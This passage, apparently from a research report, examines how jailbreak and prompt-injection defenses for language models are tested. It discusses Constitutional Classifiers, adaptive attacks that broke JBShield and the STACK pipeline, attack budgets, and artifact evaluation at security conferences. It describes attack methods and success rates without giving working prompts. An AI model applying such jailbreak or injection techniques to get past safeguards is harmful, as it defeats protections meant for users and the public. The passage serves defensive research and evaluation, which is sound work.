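The figures of 0.38 points and 23.7% are for a later version than the early prototype that had the most impressive security test. Outside testers invited by Anthropic attacked that prototype for an estimated 3,000 hours, and none of them found a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to most of the forbidden questions. But the prototype refused far too many harmless requests. When Anthropic put a later version online as a public challenge in February 2025, four participants got through all eight levels,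 one of them with a universal jailbreak.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes the successor, in which a small classifier screens all traffic and passes only suspicious conversations to a second classifier, which uses more compute and reads the prompt and reply together. Anthropic reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on real traffic and compute use 40 times lower than that of its baseline. That baseline is a single large classifier that reads whole conversations, not the 2025 system, so dividing the 2025 system's 23.7% by 40 would not give the new system's overhead. The refusal figures aren't directly comparable either, because the earlier 0.38 points is an increase over the unprotected model's refusals, while 0.05% is a rate.

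Outsiders can check little of this. Real traffic is the best sample for measuring how customers' harmless requests are treated, but it is private, and so is the data on computing overhead. Anyone can send Claude the prompts from XSTest or OR-Bench and count the refusals, but without access to the same model with the classifiers switched off, they can't tell how many the classifiers added. They also can't compare the 0.38 points with SelfDefend's 22.1%, because OR-Bench consists entirely of prompts chosen to look suspicious and ordinary traffic contains few such prompts.

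An open copy of the design makes some of these measurements possible. In *STACK* (2025), a paper for the AI conference AAAI, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues built a pipeline with classifiers before and after the model. They made the classifiers by giving an ordinary language model instructions and a few examples, without training it for the task. Existing attacks had an ASR of 0% on ClearHarm, a set of requests about catastrophic misuse, and the pipeline did better than one that used Google's ShieldGemma. An attack designed for the pipeline then reached 71%. That result is weak evidence of how often Anthropic's own classifiers fail, because those had special training and far more testing. But with the open pipeline, other researchers can remove either classifier, change its threshold and count the harmless prompts it blocks, which only Anthropic can do with the original.

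## What does artifact evaluation check, and how well does it work?

Many of the retests described so far were possible only because the original researchers had shared their code, data or models. Security conferences encourage researchers to share these artifacts through artifact evaluation. A committee separate from the one that selects the papers examines the artifacts and awards badges to those that pass. *Lessons Learned from Five Years of Artifact Evaluations at EuroSys* (D'Elia, Doudali and colleagues, 2025) dates the first artifact evaluation to a software engineering conference in 2011. Two of the smaller security conferences, ACSAC and WiSec, introduced it in 2017. USENIX Security followed in 2020, and the other three leading security conferences (CCS, NDSS and the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, or IEEE S&P) have since adopted it too.

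### A guardrail paper at USENIX Security

A team that submits a paper about a new guardrail to the first of USENIX Security's two submission rounds for 2026 has to list in the paper the artifacts it will share. It also has to make them available through an anonymous link while reviewers are still judging the paper (USENIX, 2026). If the team can't share something, perhaps because of a licence or an ethical concern, it has to explain why, and the reviewers can reject the explanation.

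Authors in this round learned on December 4, 2025 whether the conference had conditionally accepted their papers. Most then had a week to submit their artifacts on a platform that stores them permanently, such as Zenodo but not GitHub. According to USENIX's call for artifacts, the committee checks that the artifacts include everything the paper promised, match what the authors submitted with the paper, and cover the main contributions. Authors can restrict access to sensitive files but have to publish the rest. A paper that fails this check loses its acceptance.

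Nobody has to run the code at this stage, but authors who wanted the committee to run it could apply by January 29, two weeks after the final version of the paper was due. USENIX Security's *Submission instructions* call for an appendix, preferably of no more than three pages, that states the paper's main claims and explains how to reproduce each one. At least two committee members then try the artifact and have about four weeks to discuss problems with the authors, who can fix the code during that time.

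The committee announced these decisions on March 11, eight weeks after the final papers were due, so publication doesn't depend on reproducing the results. If the guardrail's results can't be reproduced, the team misses a badge, but its paper is still published.

### The same paper at IEEE S&P

IEEE S&P 2026 strongly encourages authors with accepted papers to submit artifacts, but the whole evaluation is optional, including the availability check. Authors who take part choose which badges to apply for.

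IEEE S&P's *Artifact Evaluation Process* begins with a "kick-the-tires" period, when evaluators check that they can build the software and run a minimal example. The experiments should take at most a day. If the originals took longer, the authors design a smaller version and explain why it still supports their claims. For example, a guardrail that the paper tested on 500 requests might be retested on 50. The code normally has to run on computers open to the research community. The conference's summary, *Evaluation*, reports that evaluators tested more than half of the artifacts on SPHERE, one such system.

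USENIX Security lets authors apply to have proprietary files tested even if they will never publish them, so a company could in principle let evaluators try a private guardrail. IEEE S&P won't evaluate proprietary artifacts that will never be made public.

At EuroSys, a computer systems conference with a similar process, most artifact evaluators are graduate students and early-career researchers who volunteer and handle one to three artifacts each. They also have less time than they used to, because the period between submission and decision shrank from 60 days in the first round of 2021 to 20 days in the last round of 2025.

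### What the badges mean

The "available" badge means that anyone can obtain the artifact from a permanent archive, whether or not it runs. IEEE S&P's *Badges* requires a "functional" artifact to have enough documentation for a reader to use it, include all the key components that the paper describes, and run on machines other than the authors'. The "reproduced" badge requires evaluators to obtain the paper's main results with the authors' artifact, "within an allowed tolerance". The evaluators have to decide how large the tolerance is, because the rules don't define it.

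If the guardrail paper reports an attack success rate (ASR) of 3% and the evaluators measure 4% using the paper's own attacks, requests and judge, they will presumably award the badge. The ACM calls this reproduction rather than replication, because the evaluators have not rebuilt the method. They also have not tested any new attacks.

secartifacts' *Results*, on a website that collects the outcomes of these evaluations, lists the badges that USENIX Security had awarded by June 2026, before the decisions for its second round. The same site gives totals for IEEE S&P 2026, NDSS 2025 and NDSS 2026.

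| Conference | Available | Functional | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| NDSS 2025 | 61 | 59 | 45 |
| NDSS 2026 | 112 | 97 | 70 |
| IEEE S&P 2026 | 56 | 46 | 37 |
| USENIX Security 2026, first round | 149 | 51 | 44 |

The "reproduced" badge went to 30% of the USENIX Security artifacts and 66% of those at IEEE S&P. The IEEE S&P list contains only volunteers, while USENIX Security's includes authors who shared their artifacts because they had to and didn't seek the badge, so the gap doesn't show that USENIX Security's papers are less reproducible. A missing badge doesn't usually mean that an artifact failed. At NDSS 2025, 90% of the artifacts whose authors asked for the badge got it.

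Three papers on the USENIX Security list mention jailbreaks of language models or prompt injection in their titles, and all three have only the "available" badge. A fourth paper, on attacks against language models more generally, has both the "available" and "functional" badges. The list doesn't show which badges were requested for each paper.

### Checklists at machine-learning conferences

Many papers on jailbreak defenses appear at machine-learning conferences, which mostly rely on authors to report on their own work. NeurIPS requires authors to complete a checklist confirming, for example, that they have disclosed their training details, error bars and computing resources. ICML has similar guidelines, and ICLR encourages authors to include a short reproducibility statement.

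Keita and Homan (2026) object in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* that an author who invented the results could still tick every box on the checklist. At NeurIPS 2024, researchers tested a language model that compares the checklist with the text of the paper. The model can catch an honest omission, but it can't verify that the error bars came from real runs. In the ML Reproducibility Challenge, volunteers try to replicate papers, but only after the conference has accepted them.

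Some smaller machine-learning venues go further than NeurIPS and ICML. MLSys, a conference on machine-learning systems, runs an artifact evaluation with badges much like those at the security conferences. The measures at NeurIPS and ICML that Keita and Homan describe in 2026 still depend on what authors choose to disclose. One advantage of the checklist over the "reproduced" badge is that every author has to fill it in. A checklist question about how many attempts an attacker was allowed would therefore cover every jailbreak paper at the conference, while a committee that reruns code checks only the papers whose authors apply.

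### Do committees lead to more working code?

The best-known evidence comes from Olszewski, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility*. They examined 744 papers from the four leading security conferences, published from 2013 to 2022, whose authors had trained a machine-learning model. They found code for 298 of them and allowed up to an hour to get each artifact working, plus up to ten hours to train a model. About 44% of the artifacts ran, and 20% (59 papers, or 8% of the original 744) gave results within 5% of the published ones.

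Two later papers draw opposite conclusions about artifact evaluation from the study by Olszewski and colleagues, and both go beyond what it found. Keita and Homan write that evaluation committees brought no statistically significant improvement in the availability or functionality of artifacts. Rani and Rossow (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, write that the study shows that evaluation improves the rate of successful reproduction.

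They ran a statistical test only for the effect of artifact evaluation on availability. They compared the share of papers with code before 2020, the year USENIX Security introduced its committee, with the share from 2020 on, and found no significant difference (p = 0.068). The test combined all four conferences, although CCS didn't introduce a committee until 2023, and NDSS and IEEE S&P had none when the study appeared. It could therefore have missed a real improvement at USENIX Security.

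The study did find that evaluated artifacts from USENIX Security 2020 to 2022 ran more often than unevaluated ones. But there were too few artifacts for a statistical test, and researchers who volunteer for evaluation probably have better code to begin with.

#### A comparison of two committees

*Reproducibility in Applied Security Conferences* (Olszewski, Lu and colleagues, 2025) covers 2,009 papers published from 2013 to 2023 at four similar conferences. Two of them, ACSAC and WiSec, introduced artifact evaluation committees in 2017, and the other two had none. Across all four, the share of papers with code rose from 3% to 50%. Because code sharing was growing so quickly anyway, simply comparing the years before and after a committee was introduced reveals little about its effect.

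They therefore also compared artifacts within each conference. At ACSAC, evaluated artifacts were more likely to run than the others, by 7 to 54 percentage points (95% confidence interval). At WiSec, the interval was from 18 points less likely to 27 points more likely, so there was no sign of a benefit.

The committees' procedures may explain the difference. At WiSec, the committee tried the artifact and told the authors the outcome. At ACSAC, evaluators and authors corresponded for a month, and the authors had several chances to fix problems. Self-selection could explain some of ACSAC's advantage, but authors at WiSec also chose whether to take part, and the evaluated artifacts there did no better. The conferences also differed in size and in how prominently they advertised the process, and the intervals are wide enough that evaluation may also have had a modest benefit at WiSec. Still,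 the result is some evidence in favor of USENIX Security's current process, which includes a similar discussion period.

### What happens to badged artifacts later

A badge records what evaluators managed to do at one time, usually with the authors available to help. Mirkovic, Liang and Balenson (2026), in *Measuring Ease of Reuse for Security Research Artifacts with Results-Reproduced Badges*, tested how much of this lasts. They took 97 artifacts with the "reproduced" badge from ACSAC and the Privacy Enhancing Technologies Symposium, some from 2020 and some from a recent year. They didn't contact the authors, though they did use web searches and AI tools to solve problems, and they generally gave each artifact an hour. Ballon (2026), in *Even Verified Cybersecurity Research Artifacts Can Be Hard to Reuse*, gives the breakdown:

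| Outcome | Artifacts |
|---|---|
| Missing, or lacking essential parts | 12 |
| Needed hardware or software that the team's standard setup lacked | 23 |
| Did not run within an hour | 19 |
| Ran, but took ten minutes or more of active work | 20 |
| Ran with less than ten minutes of active work | 23 |

The researchers could reuse only 43 of the 97 artifacts, or 44%. (The 2023 study, where most artifacts had no badge, also found that 44% ran, but the match is a coincidence.) But the 23 that needed special resources may work for someone who has them. Of the 62 that the team could properly try, 69% ran.

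The study did not set out to check whether the original committees had made mistakes, and it gives little reason to think they often had. Software can break quickly. Three artifacts stopped working within four months, presumably because something they depended on had changed. Evaluators may also have had access that later users lack. In their first study, Olszewski and colleagues followed the instructions for 19 badged artifacts from USENIX Security 2022 and agreed with the committee on 15. Most of the disagreements came from outdated software packages or from data that the artifacts' authors had shared with the committee but not with the public.

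Other failures are harder to blame on age. In their second study, Olszewski and colleagues found an artifact with all three badges that contained only supplementary figures. Other artifacts with an "available" badge were empty GitHub repositories. The authors may have removed the files after the evaluation, or the committee may have missed the problem. The committees' reports would help settle this, but in 2022 USENIX Security published the badges and the authors' instructions without explaining how evaluators reached each decision.

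#### Badges on studies that use language models

Two software engineering studies are closer to jailbreak research because the papers they cover also depend on language models. One of them, *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues, 2025), started with 85 papers from two 2024 conferences. Eighteen used OpenAI models and seemed to have complete artifacts. Only five of these could be run; two reproduced in part and none in full. The most common obstacles were missing files and unspecified software versions, and several papers had used models that OpenAI had since retired.

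Sixteen of the papers had the ACM's "reusable" badge, which ranks above "functional" and requires an artifact to be complete, working and well documented. (The paper's breakdown by conference adds up to 15, which hardly changes the result.) A year after the evaluation, half of the 16 had serious gaps. Four artifacts were incomplete, three didn't work and one lacked the documentation needed to rerun it. The three that didn't work may have worked in 2024, but age is a less likely explanation for the four incomplete ones, since files normally stay in a repository unless somebody deletes them. With so few papers, the share among badged artifacts in general could be far from half.

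The five reruns also show why "reproduced" is hard to define for a language model. One paper reported that GPT-4 correctly translated 79.9% of a set of Python programs into other languages, but didn't specify the version of GPT-4. In 15 reruns with one dated version, the rate was between about 46% and 55%. In another paper's test of how well GPT-3.5 finds security flaws in code, the precision of one setup varied from 50% to 82% over 30 runs. The published 75% lies within that range, but an evaluator who ran the test only once could have confirmed or rejected it by luck.

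Siddiq, Islam-Gomes and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Software Engineering*, cover far more papers (640) but in less depth. They read the papers and inspected the repositories for warning signs such as missing scripts, unclear instructions or unnamed software versions. They conclude that a badge often shows that an artifact exists but doesn't guarantee that it runs properly or will still work years later. This agrees with the smaller study, although inspecting a repository gives weaker evidence than trying to run its contents.

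### What the process is good for

The availability rule at USENIX Security would be worth having even if every badge expired after a year. In the first round alone, it put 149 sets of artifacts in permanent archives, and code can be useful long after it stops running. For example, the system in *Jailbreak Foundry* read the original code of the attacks it rebuilt, without running it, and found details that the papers had left out.

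Other people look at these files. Rani and Rossow found that the GitHub repositories in their collection of artifacts from the four leading security conferences averaged 127 stars (a kind of bookmark) and 19 copies each. A few popular projects may have raised these averages a lot, but 71% of the repositories had been copied at least once.

The optional stage catches broken code while the authors still remember how it works and have a reason to fix it. It also makes them write down which command supports which claim. Without that record, someone who runs the code may not know what to compare the output with. In their first study, Olszewski and colleagues ran an artifact that was supposed to demonstrate a performance improvement, but it printed only "DONE!".

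However, the authors decide which claims to list, and D'Elia and colleagues report little contact between paper reviewers and artifact evaluators. Evaluators may therefore reproduce a different result from the one that persuaded the reviewers. Evaluators also don't normally check whether the code is safe to run. Rani and Rossow scanned 1,388 artifacts with automatic tools, and about 45% of the warnings they reviewed pointed to a plausible security risk.

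Keita and Homan raise a different objection, that working code can produce plausible results without having produced the ones in the paper. An author could run an experiment many times, publish the best run and submit honest code that usually does a little worse. This is more of a problem for the "functional" badge than for "reproduced", where evaluators at least compare the numbers, but an unspecified tolerance leaves room for it there too. (Keita and Homan have built a system that is meant to solve this problem, so they have an interest in stressing it.)

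Artifact evaluation doesn't test whether a paper's conclusion is true, and many of the people involved don't want it to. According to Keita and Homan, a panel at a 2023 systems workshop agreed that evaluators should focus on making artifacts available and reusable, not on matching exact numbers. Olszewski and colleagues note that rerunning faulty code repeats its errors. TAR, the defense against harmful fine-tuning, could reasonably have earned a "reproduced" badge despite the data-loading fault in its original tests.

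## What would artifact evaluation have to add for jailbreak defenses?

The 2025 paper by Zhang, Zhai and colleagues on JBShield, the detector that reads a model's activations, received all three of USENIX Security's badges ("available", "functional" and "reproduced"). A year later, Derya and Sunar got past the defense with new attacks designed for it. Both findings can be correct, because the committee checked only the original attacks.

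### What JBShield's badges covered

A *USENIX Security ’25 Artifact Appendix* (2025) gives the developers' instructions for evaluators and lists three claims: that the method helps explain how jailbreaks work, that the detector averages 95% accuracy across five models, and that the full system cuts the average attack success rate (ASR) from 61% to 2%. The experiments take about one, four and two hours of computing and need at least two graphics cards with 24 GB of memory each.

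The two hours for the last claim limited what the evaluators could test. For five of the nine attacks, Zhang and colleagues had generated 50 new prompts per attack against each defended model and stored them in the artifact. For the other four, they drew 50 prompts from their existing collection. Rerunning GCG on five models would take far longer than two hours, so the evaluators presumably sent the stored prompts. This confirms that those prompts fail, but not that the search that produced them worked well, because a search with a bug would also have produced failing prompts and the artifact would have earned the same badge.

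None of the three claims in the appendix covers the paper's own adaptive attacks, for which Derya and Sunar found no public code. USENIX Security's "functional" badge requires an artifact to include all of a paper's key components, so an evaluator who had read the adaptive results could have asked for the code. But evaluators naturally start from the authors' list of claims.

Having the code wouldn't have revealed the larger problem. Derya and Sunar needed three attempts to find an attack that worked well, which is too much to expect of a volunteer evaluator who has only a few weeks and other artifacts to check.

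Two other defenses that failed in *The Attacker Moves Second* also come from leading security conferences. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2025) appeared at USENIX Security, with its code released. *DataSentinel* (2025) appeared at IEEE S&P, and its abstract claims that the detector works against both existing and adaptive attacks. Artifact evaluation is optional at both conferences, so neither publication nor released code shows that evaluators ran these defenses. JBShield is therefore the only confirmed case among the three of a "reproduced" defense that failed, and one case shows that this can happen but not how often.

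A badge doesn't settle disagreements between papers either. IEEE S&P's *Accepted Artifacts* lists all three badges for the 2026 survey that introduced Security Cube. The survey's results for Llama Guard conflict with those of Wang and colleagues, and reproducing one group's figure doesn't explain why the other group got a different one.

### Which disagreements could a committee remove?

Unpinned models are the easiest problem to fix, at least when the weights are public. Authors can give the exact file, its checksum (a short code that changes if the file does), the numerical precision and the chat template. The template matters because some templates insert the current date into the prompt, so the same program sends different text on different days. For a commercial model, authors can only record the dated snapshot and the day of the test, since an evaluation committee can't make the company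 keep the snapshot available.

Stored prompts and replies help with both kinds of model. Anyone can apply a new judge to the saved replies, even after the company has retired the model. These files are small enough that storage is no reason to omit them. *JBShield*'s whole archive is a 32.7 MB download, and the paper's appendix reports 6,520 jailbreak prompts for the Mistral model alone. A committee could refuse the "functional" badge to a jailbreak paper without these files.

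A committee can also require authors to name the judge model and give its instructions and threshold. Establishing whether the judge is accurate is harder. To choose the judge for JailbreakBench, Chao and colleagues had three experts label a set of prompts and replies, then compared six candidates on 300 examples. They picked Llama 3 70B with a custom prompt, which agreed with the experts 90.7% of the time but flagged 11.6% of the harmless cases. Those examples don't include replies from defenses proposed later, so researchers who propose a new defense need to label some of its replies themselves.

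For checking attack budgets, a log of every attempt and its result is more useful than a rerun. If the artifact includes one, an evaluator can count the attempts to see whether the defended and undefended models faced the same number. The committee can't make two papers choose the same budget, but a later reader can use the logs to cut the longer test down to the length of the shorter one.

Evaluators can't currently fault a paper for lacking an over-refusal test, because they only check the claims made in it. JBShield's artifact includes ordinary harmless instructions, but none of its three claims is about harmless requests that look dangerous. The committee would need to require a claim about usefulness in every defense paper. Beyer and colleagues point out that testing for over-refusal takes little computing, since it needs only one reply per prompt. They suggest extending XSTest or adopting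 part of CoCoNot, a dataset with 1,306 similar prompts that they say nobody had yet used to test a defense.

The rule would have to cover more than refusals. *SecFid* (Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can resist a planted instruction either by treating it as ordinary text or by dropping it. If a user asks for a translation of an email that contains such an instruction, a model that silently omits it gets a perfect security score even though the translation is incomplete. *SecFid* measures both security and lost content on 1,168 test cases.

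Artifact evaluation can do least about the remaining problem, weak attacks. An evaluator can confirm that an attack runs and that it works when the defense is off, but nobody can rule out a better attack in four weeks.

### An imagined submission

Suppose a team submits a guardrail for an open model with 8 billion parameters. The team reports that the guardrail lowers the ASR from 60% to 3% on 200 harmful requests, with ten attempts at each, and blocks 1% of harmless prompts. The table lists what the artifact should contain and what an evaluator could do with it. The times are rough guesses for someone with one or two graphics cards.

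| What the artifact contains | What the evaluator does | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model and guardrail files, precision, chat template, system prompt | Download them and compare checksums | 1 hour |
| All 200 requests, and how the team chose them | Look for duplicates and for overlap with the training data | 2 hours |
| Every attack prompt, reply and verdict, with the guardrail on and off | Recompute each ASR in the paper | 1 hour |
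| The judge, its instructions and threshold, and the team's hand labels | Label 100 replies without seeing the verdicts | Half a day |
| A log of attempts and computation for each request | Count attempts with the guardrail on and off | 1 hour |
| Harmless prompts, both ordinary and alarming, with replies | Rerun them at the published threshold | Half a day |
| Code for all attacks, including adaptive ones that failed | Run it on 20 requests with the guardrail on and off | 1 day |

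An evaluator can recompute the ASR from stored verdicts without a graphics card, and the result should exactly match the published number. If it doesn't, the evaluator has found an error in the paper within an hour.

Evaluators who generate new replies should expect a similar number of successful attacks rather than identical text, because processing prompts in groups can change the replies even at a sampling temperature of zero. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolbox from a group at the Technical University of Munich, reports that with standard software, only 19% of Llama 3.1 8B's replies to grouped prompts matched its replies to the same prompts sent one at a time. The toolbox's corrected code raised this to 71%.

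How similar depends on the size of the rerun. Since IEEE S&P accepts scaled-down experiments, the team might offer a test on 50 requests drawn at random from a large pool. If the true ASR is 3%, five or more successes in 50 would happen less than 2% of the time, and it would be reasonable to pass the guardrail with up to four. But a guardrail with a true ASR of 10% would also pass, with probability

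P(at most 4 successes in 50, at 10% each) = 43%

With 200 requests, an equally strict limit is 11 successes, and the same bad guardrail would pass only 1.7% of the time. Evaluators who scale down a rerun can therefore award a "reproduced" badge to a result that is wrong by a factor of three. It would be better to keep all 200 requests and save time elsewhere, for example by sending stored attack prompts instead of repeating the search.

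The last row of the table is the closest the evaluator can get to checking the attack's strength. With the guardrail off, the attack should succeed on about 12 of the 20 requests. If it succeeds on only two, the low ASR in the paper probably comes from a broken attack. The evaluator can also raise the guardrail's threshold until it flags almost nothing and run the adaptive attack again. If the attack still fails, its failure at the original threshold isn't evidence that the guardrail works.

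JBShield would still have received its badges with these additions. But its archive would have included the code for the adaptive attacks, and Derya and Sunar could have used it as a starting point.

### Tools that researchers already use

JailbreakBench's archive already covers most of the files in the table, because each entry holds the prompt, the reply, the verdict, the number of queries and the attack's settings. Within two months of the first release, other researchers, including the developers of Google's Gemini 1.5, had used its prompts, its judge's instructions or its requests. The benchmark also has code for five defenses, and a researcher can wrap one around a model in a few lines and then query the defended model.

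Chao and colleagues deliberately standardized defenses but not attacks, because a good attack on one defense may differ greatly from a good attack on another. *AdversariaLLM* provides 12 attacks, and its companion package JudgeZoo provides 13 judges and warns users whose settings differ from the originals. But *AdversariaLLM* is designed for defenses built into the model, so it can't yet test an add-on such as SmoothLLM directly, and it works mainly with open-weight models. A team with a new guardrail would have to connect *AdversariaLLM* to Chao and colleagues' benchmark on its own.

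*AdversariaLLM* is most useful for measuring attack budgets. It tracks queries, running time and arithmetic operations, and it separates the effort of finding a prompt from the effort of sampling replies to it. This separation would have made the comparison between GCG and the 392-reply attack on Llama 2 13B much easier to interpret. The toolbox also records every token given to the model.

It also fixes a less obvious fault. Attacks like GCG search over tokens, but a real attacker types text. Some token sequences can't result from any text because the tokenizer would merge two neighboring tokens into one. In 3,000 runs of GCG, the toolbox's filter caught 2% more of these impossible sequences than existing filters, and 94% of the runs contained at least one. An evaluator could catch the same fault without special tools by sending the stored prompts as plain text.

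Public challenges let outsiders attack a defense. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) is a dataset from one such challenge, in which participants adapted their prompt injections to the system they were attacking. A challenge tests for weak attacks better than a committee could, although its result depends on who enters and what the prize is. USENIX Security already lets authors submit a live instance on the web, but it only has to stay up during the evaluation. Keeping it open for a year afterwards would let later attackers try the defense without installing it.

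#### Signed records of experiments

Keita and Homan want conferences to require a record that ties the numbers in a paper to a computation that actually took place. Their system, K-Veritas, watches an experiment and notes the code, the settings, the hardware activity and the output. An independent service then signs the record. In their notation the result is a pair

A = (R, σ), where σ = Sign(Hash(R))

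R is the record, Hash turns it into a short code, and σ is the signature, made with a key that the authors don't hold. If someone changes a single digit in R, the signature no longer matches.

K-Veritas would detect authors editing a number after the run. It also counts runs, including failed and interrupted ones, so authors who published only their best run would have to do the others outside the system to hide them. Keita and Homan admit that K-Veritas does not prevent this.

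K-Veritas is in use and has a public registry, but its designers are still asking conferences to require such records. Its use for jailbreak research is limited because much of the work happens on a company's servers, and monitoring on the researcher's machine can record only the text sent and received. An honest record also doesn't make a weak attack a better test of a defense.

#### Language models as assistants to evaluators

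*Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* (Heye, Kindermann and colleagues, 2026) presents a toolkit with three parts. The first rates how reproducible a paper looks from its text and instructions. The second is an agent that reads the artifact's documentation, runs commands, and uses the error messages to try again until the code runs or the agent gives up. The third looks for common flaws in method, such as a test with an unrealistic share of attacks.

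The combined toolkit, tested on papers that Olszewski and colleagues had checked by hand, classified 72% of them correctly, and the agent set up 28% of the artifacts that people had managed to run. The 72% is less impressive if most of the papers were irreproducible. Only 8% of the full collection gave matching results, so a program that rejected every paper would be right 92% of the time by that standard. The flaw detector identified seven flaws with an F1 above 92%, but the labelled collection for this task has only 30 papers.

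The agent is worth taking seriously because it takes on the dullest work in artifact evaluation, setting up someone else's code, and when it fails it leaves a log that saves the evaluator some time. The 28% will probably rise with better models, since the agents in *Jailbreak Foundry* already rebuilt whole attacks. The text ratings call for more caution, because authors who know about them can write papers that sound reproducible.

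Heye and colleagues leave badge decisions to people. They tested the toolkit on papers that were already public and propose that conferences adopt it.

### Proposals still waiting for a trial

Beyer and colleagues propose that each benchmark provide a small shared subset alongside its full test set, though no benchmark has yet tested this plan. They want the benchmark's documentation to state which claims each set can support, so that reviewers can cite it when a paper bases its main claim on the small subset. They also propose releasing new test requests about once a quarter.

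The quarterly releases also make defenses difficult to compare. If the spring requests are harder than the winter ones, a defense tested in spring will look worse than one tested in winter. Someone would have to rerun the older defenses on each new set, and most research code doesn't keep working for long.

Mirkovic and Balenson (2026), in *Position Paper*, propose "living artifacts", which start easily on public research computers and which other people can run and extend in new versions. Whoever breaks a jailbreak defense could then add the attack to its artifact, so the next team would find the defense and its strongest known attack in the same place. Somebody would have to maintain the artifact, though, and researchers get little credit for maintenance.

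### Objections

The checks in the table take two to three working days in total, which is a lot to ask of a volunteer. IEEE S&P already warns authors for 2027 that its evaluation period is shorter than those of other conferences. But the most useful requirement, a complete set of files, takes evaluators very little time to check, and a script can do much of the counting. USENIX Security also lets authors share their own hardware with evaluators. Nobody can do much to speed up labelling replies by hand, so a conference short of volunteers could do that check only for papers whose ASR depends on a few verdicts.

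#### Publishing prompts that work

An archive of jailbreaks can be misused, and many researchers have withheld theirs for that reason. Chao and colleagues argue that releasing them does more good than harm, partly because developers can train models to resist them. HarmBench also released its attack prompts. The argument for release is convincing for prompts that work only on old open models, because anyone can already strip those models of their safety training. It is weaker for a method that gets detailed answers about weapons from a current commercial model, because the company may need weeks to respond.

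Conferences have ways to handle the dangerous cases. IEEE S&P can delay the release of an artifact, as it does for software exploits under embargo. ACM CCS promised in its 2025 *Call for Artifacts* to keep artifacts confidential, and it accepted ones that would never be public. Authors could publish the checksum of a sealed file so they can't swap the prompts before the embargo ends. Failed prompts are much less risky to release, and they make up nearly all of the evidence in a paper that reports an ASR of 3%.

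#### Closed systems

A company that sells a guardrail usually won't release it. Confidential review lets a committee check the numbers, but other researchers still have to trust the committee, and they can't test the guardrail against future attacks. IEEE S&P avoids this by refusing to evaluate such guardrails, but then nobody checks them.

Query access would be a reasonable compromise if outsiders could turn the guardrail on and off. They could then send the same prompts in both settings and measure the drop in ASR and the added refusals without seeing any weights. The company would have to trust them with the unprotected model, so it would probably offer this access only to a few people it had vetted.

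#### Tests that become targets

Once a badge depends on a standard suite, developers will tune their defenses to it, much as R2D2 ended up resisting the kind of attack it was trained on. Fresh requests stop a guardrail from memorizing the questions, but a developer who knows that the suite uses GCG and PAIR can still build a defense that stops those two attacks and little else. The suite should therefore be a minimum, supplemented by at least one attack that the authors designed to break their own defense, and preferably another from somebody else. Even as a minimum, the suite would help by giving every paper a few results that readers can compare directly.

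#### No finite test proves robustness

An artifact evaluation committee can run a thousand attacks on a defense and still miss one that works. Some researchers might conclude that a badge does more harm than good, because readers will take it as a security certificate. That risk is real, since "results reproduced" next to a 0% attack success rate is easy to misread.

Printing the test conditions beside the badge would be better than dropping it, since the check behind it catches broken code and missing files. The note for JBShield could have read: "Average attack success rate of 2% on five models, nine published attacks, 50 stored prompts per attack; adaptive attacks not checked." Anyone planning to rely on the defense would then have known to test it against adaptive attacks.
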